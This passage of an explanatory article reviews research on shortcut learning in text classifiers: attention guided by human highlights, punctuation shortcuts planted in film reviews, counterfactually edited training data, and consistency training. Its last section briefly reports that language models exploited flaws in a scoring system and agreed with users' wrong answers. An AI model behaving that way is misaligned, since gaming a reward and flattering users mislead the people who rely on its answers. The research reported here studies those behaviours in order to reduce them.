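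Herrewijnen and colleagues think the second task acts as noise and makes it harder for the model to memorise a small training set. To test this, they shuffled the labels, so a model could reduce its training loss only by memorising. The unguided BERT began memorising after about 100 steps, but the guided models did not. Their loss curves looked much alike whether the guidance came from human highlights or random words.

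A third kind of guidance spread attention evenly over all the words and performed about as well as no guidance. This fits the noise explanation, because an even spread gives the model no arbitrary pattern to match. But the shuffled-label test shows only that guidance hinders memorising, not that this caused the better scores on real labels. The unguided model's three runs on 500 reviews also varied a lot, with a standard deviation of 0.16, so a bad run may have exaggerated the gain.

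The researchers then used SHAP to see whether the models' explanations had changed. On SST, one version of guidance raised the agreement between BERT's attention and human highlights from 0.49 to 0.83, on a scale where 0.5 is chance. The agreement between SHAP's explanations and the same highlights fell from 0.64 to 0.61. Across their experiments, SHAP's explanations matched human highlights more closely when the classifier was more accurate, regardless of how its attention had changed.

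### Planted punctuation

In one experiment, human highlights did clearly better than random words. Herrewijnen and colleagues took 500 film reviews and planted a shortcut in 25%, 50% or 75% of them. They replaced every full stop and question mark with an exclamation mark in positive reviews, and every full stop and exclamation mark with a question mark in negative ones.

The researchers tested the models on reviews with matching punctuation marks, on unmodified reviews, and on reviews with the marks flipped. A model that ignored punctuation would do equally well on all three. The table shows F1 for the distance measure they selected for each model, averaged over three runs.

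| Model and attention target | Unmodified, 25% planted | Unmodified, 50% | Unmodified, 75% | Flipped, 25% | Flipped, 50% | Flipped, 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, none | 0.89 | 0.83 | 0.55 | 0.07 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| BERT, human highlights | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.27 | 0.07 | 0.01 |
| BERT, random words | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.09 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| DeBERTa, none | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.51 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
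| DeBERTa, human highlights | 0.89 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.73 | 0.30 | 0.37 |
| DeBERTa, random words | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.52 | 0.21 | 0.20 |

On reviews with matching marks, BERT scored 1.00 in every case and DeBERTa scored between 0.95 and 1.00. An ordinary test set with the same planted marks would therefore not have revealed the problem.

With 75% of the reviews altered, training BERT to attend to the words people had highlighted raised its score on unmodified reviews from 0.55 to 0.83, while training it to attend to random words raised the score only to 0.57. The random words never included the planted punctuation marks, so both kinds of training drew attention away from punctuation. The difference in scores therefore probably comes from the words people highlighted.

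BERT still got nearly every flipped review wrong. It had apparently learned to use opinion words when the punctuation was uninformative, but it still followed the punctuation when the two conflicted. DeBERTa improved more, from 0.05 to 0.37 on flipped reviews, though the reported standard deviation is 0.24 and the model evidently still relied on punctuation for many answers. The benefit also depended on the distance measure. With three of the other four measures, DeBERTa scored between 0.06 and 0.08 with human highlights, no better than with random words. Raising λ made human highlights more effective.

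For BERT, SHAP's agreement with the highlights rose only from 0.54 to 0.55 in the 75% condition. Herrewijnen and colleagues suggest that the model's decision process changed only subtly or that SHAP can't detect the change.

A simpler reason is that the agreement score barely depends on where punctuation is ranked. A film review in this dataset has about 489 tokens on average, of which people highlighted 33. If 25 of the other 456 are planted marks, moving all of them from the top of the ranking to the bottom raises the agreement by only about 0.05. Checking the marks' own scores, as Bastings and colleagues did with their invented tokens, would better test whether the explanation had improved.

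### Reviews edited to reverse the label

Another approach is to change the data so that the shortcut no longer predicts the label. Kaushik and colleagues did this with the edited film reviews described earlier. Some editors replaced adjectives, some put praise in sarcastic quotation marks, and some changed a rating from 3 out of 10 to 8 out of 10.

Suppose 100 reviews contain "horror", 70 of them negative and 30 positive. The editors rewrite each review to reverse its verdict but leave the word in place, which adds 70 positive reviews and 30 negative. "Horror" now appears in 100 reviews of each kind and no longer predicts the verdict. The same happens to any word or punctuation mark that the editors leave alone, so nobody has to identify the shortcut in advance.

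The table compares models trained on 3,400 original reviews with models trained on 1,700 originals and their edited versions. The LSTM reads the text in both directions.

| Model and training data | Original reviews | Edited reviews | Amazon | Twitter | Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, originals only | 80.4% | 59.6% | 65.9% | 55.3% | 78.0% |
| LSTM, originals and edits | 81.5% | 92.0% | 82.7% | 68.7% | 86.2% |
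| BERT, originals only | 90.2% | 86.1% | 80.0% | 79.3% | 85.3% |
| BERT, originals and edits | 88.5% | 95.1% | 85.1% | 82.9% | 89.4% |

The results on Amazon, Twitter and Yelp are the most informative because nobody edited those texts. Training on edits helped in 14 of 15 comparisons across five kinds of model. BERT lost 1.7 points on the original reviews, as one would expect if it had stopped using a pattern that is useful there.

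High accuracy on the edited reviews is weaker evidence. "Horror" goes with negative verdicts in the originals and positive ones in the edits, so a model that can recognise an edited review could still rely on the word by treating it as negative in originals and positive in edits. Kaushik and colleagues checked for this and found that BERT could tell edited reviews from originals 77.3% of the time. The gains on other websites suggest that the models didn't rely mainly on recognising edited reviews.

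The researchers also looked at the words with the largest weights in a linear classifier. Words such as "horror" and "romantic" lost their influence after training on both kinds of review. In a linear classifier, a word's weight is its actual effect on the score, so what the model relied on and its explanation improved together. They did not run a similar check on the explanations of BERT or the LSTM.

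### Why the edits help

Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues (2021) offer a simple linear model of the effect in *Explaining the Efficacy of Counterfactually Augmented Data*. As in the earlier beer-brand example, a confounder links a core feature to a spurious one, and the spurious feature is useful only when the classifier measures the core feature with error.

With every other effect and variance in their formula set to 1, and a measurement error of variance s, the weights are

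core weight = 3 / (3 + 2s)

spurious weight = s / (3 + 2s)

With no error, the weights are 1 and 0. When s is 1, they are 0.6 and 0.2, and as s grows they approach 0 and 0.5. Similarly, a network that reads sarcasm badly measures the reviewer's opinion with error. Edited reviews break the connection between the spurious feature and the label, so using that feature no longer helps even a network that makes such errors.

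The model also predicts the effect of replacing parts of the training text with random words. Replacing the core words should make a classifier depend more on spurious ones and do worse on other data, while replacing the other words should do less harm there or even help. In the 2021 paper, Kaushik and colleagues replaced the words people had marked as evidence, and a linear classifier's accuracy fell by 11% on film reviews and 28.7% on Yelp. When they replaced all the other words, accuracy fell by 10% on film reviews but rose by 1.5% on Yelp.

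Words selected by attention weights did not show this pattern. The researchers propose using the test to judge whether an explanation method has found the core features. It doesn't test faithfulness, because a method that correctly highlights a model's shortcut would fail it.

### What the editors leave untouched

A model will learn to ignore a feature that editors seldom change, even if it is a core feature. *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (2021) analyses this problem of incomplete edits. For example, a negative review might call a film "terrible" and add that half the audience left early. An editor may change "terrible" to "wonderful" and add that the remaining half cheered, but leave the early departures in place. That detail then appears with both labels, just as "horror" does, so the model learns to ignore it.

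People also disagree about what to change. When two editors revised the same review, the places they edited overlapped by 25.5% on average, and by less for long reviews. Human highlights have a similar weakness, since a text often contains more evidence than one person marks. Editing is also slow, at about five minutes per review, and the whole study, including its inference data, cost $10,778.

Automatic edits were initially a poor substitute for human ones. In the 2021 paper, BERT did 4.9% to 21.5% better on Amazon reviews after training on human edits than after training on the output of programs that rewrite positive text as negative and vice versa. Howard, Singer and colleagues (2022), in *NeuroCounterfactuals*, argued that minimal edits are too simple. They had a language model rewrite each review with larger and more varied changes, and in some settings training on these rewrites worked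 better than training on the human edits.

### Edits written by a language model

For natural language inference, an editor can keep the hypothesis fixed and change the premise until the label changes, as Srikanth and Rudinger did for their test. Kaushik and colleagues tested BERT on such edited premises. It scored 54.3% after training on 500,000 ordinary SNLI pairs, which contain artefacts, but 64.6% after training on only 8,300 pairs that included edits and lacked those artefacts.

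Román Jaimes automated the editing in 2025. The method finds word pairs in the hypothesis that strongly predict a label, such as "nobody is", and has GPT-5 mini rewrite the premise. For the hypothesis "The boys are outside", GPT-5 mini moved two boys on a trampoline indoors, which changed the label from entailment to contradiction. The method kept an edit only if two language models both accepted it. In the resulting test set, half of the examples with "nobody is" are labeled contradiction, compared with all of them in SNLI.

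The main measure is *consistency*, the share of original and edited pairs on which the model gets both versions right.

| Further training of ELECTRA-Small | Original SNLI accuracy | Accuracy on originals and edits | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.4% | 81.6% | 63.5% |
| Edits and their originals only | 84.1% | 90.4% | 81.0% |
| The same, mixed with fresh SNLI examples | 88.4% | 90.3% | 81.0% |

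Training only on the edits and their originals lowered performance on ordinary SNLI examples by 5.3 points. Román Jaimes avoided most of this loss by adding an equal number of SNLI examples, randomly selected again for each pass through the data. Consistency was just as high.

The gain is real for this kind of edit, but the same procedure produced the training and test edits, and the experiment included no independent dataset. The edits may also leave a shortcut behind, because the method never edits a premise to make the label neutral. In SNLI, examples containing "tall human" are always labeled neutral, so about half of them should still be neutral in the edited set, where only a sixth of all examples are. A model could keep treating the phrase as a sign of "neutral" and often be right.

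### Training for consistent answers

Training on edited data works because someone supplies the correct label for the new text. *Consistency training* is meant to work without those supplied labels. It trains a model to give similar answers to related prompts, often using the model's own answers as the labels. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) tested how this affects a language model that has already learned a shortcut.

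Researchers fine-tuned models on restaurant reviews, keeping only positive reviews that mentioned "ambiance" and negative ones that didn't. The models learned to treat the word as a sign of a positive review. They then applied seven consistency methods and tested the models on reviews where the link was reversed.

In these experiments, training against shortcuts had no systematic effect. The models followed the shortcut less often afterwards in 50% of 173 runs. The two methods with the largest average effects train a model to respond to a prompt containing a misleading cue as it would without the cue. The version that matches internal activations increased shortcut errors by 9.5 points on average, while the version that matches outputs reduced them by 13.2 points. Each version had 20 runs, and neither result was statistically significant.

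The same methods had clear effects on other behaviours. Matching activations reduced how often models exploited flaws in a scoring system by 55.2 points, but increased how often they agreed with users' wrong answers by 18.8 points. Africa and Mani suggest that consistency training tends to remove behaviour that varies from prompt to prompt and strengthen behaviour that is already stable.

The "ambiance" shortcut may have survived because the reviews used for consistency training apparently came from the same filtered collection as the original training data, so the word agreed with the label there too. A model that relied on the word could answer correctly every time, however the researchers phrased the prompt, and its answers would not contradict the shortcut.
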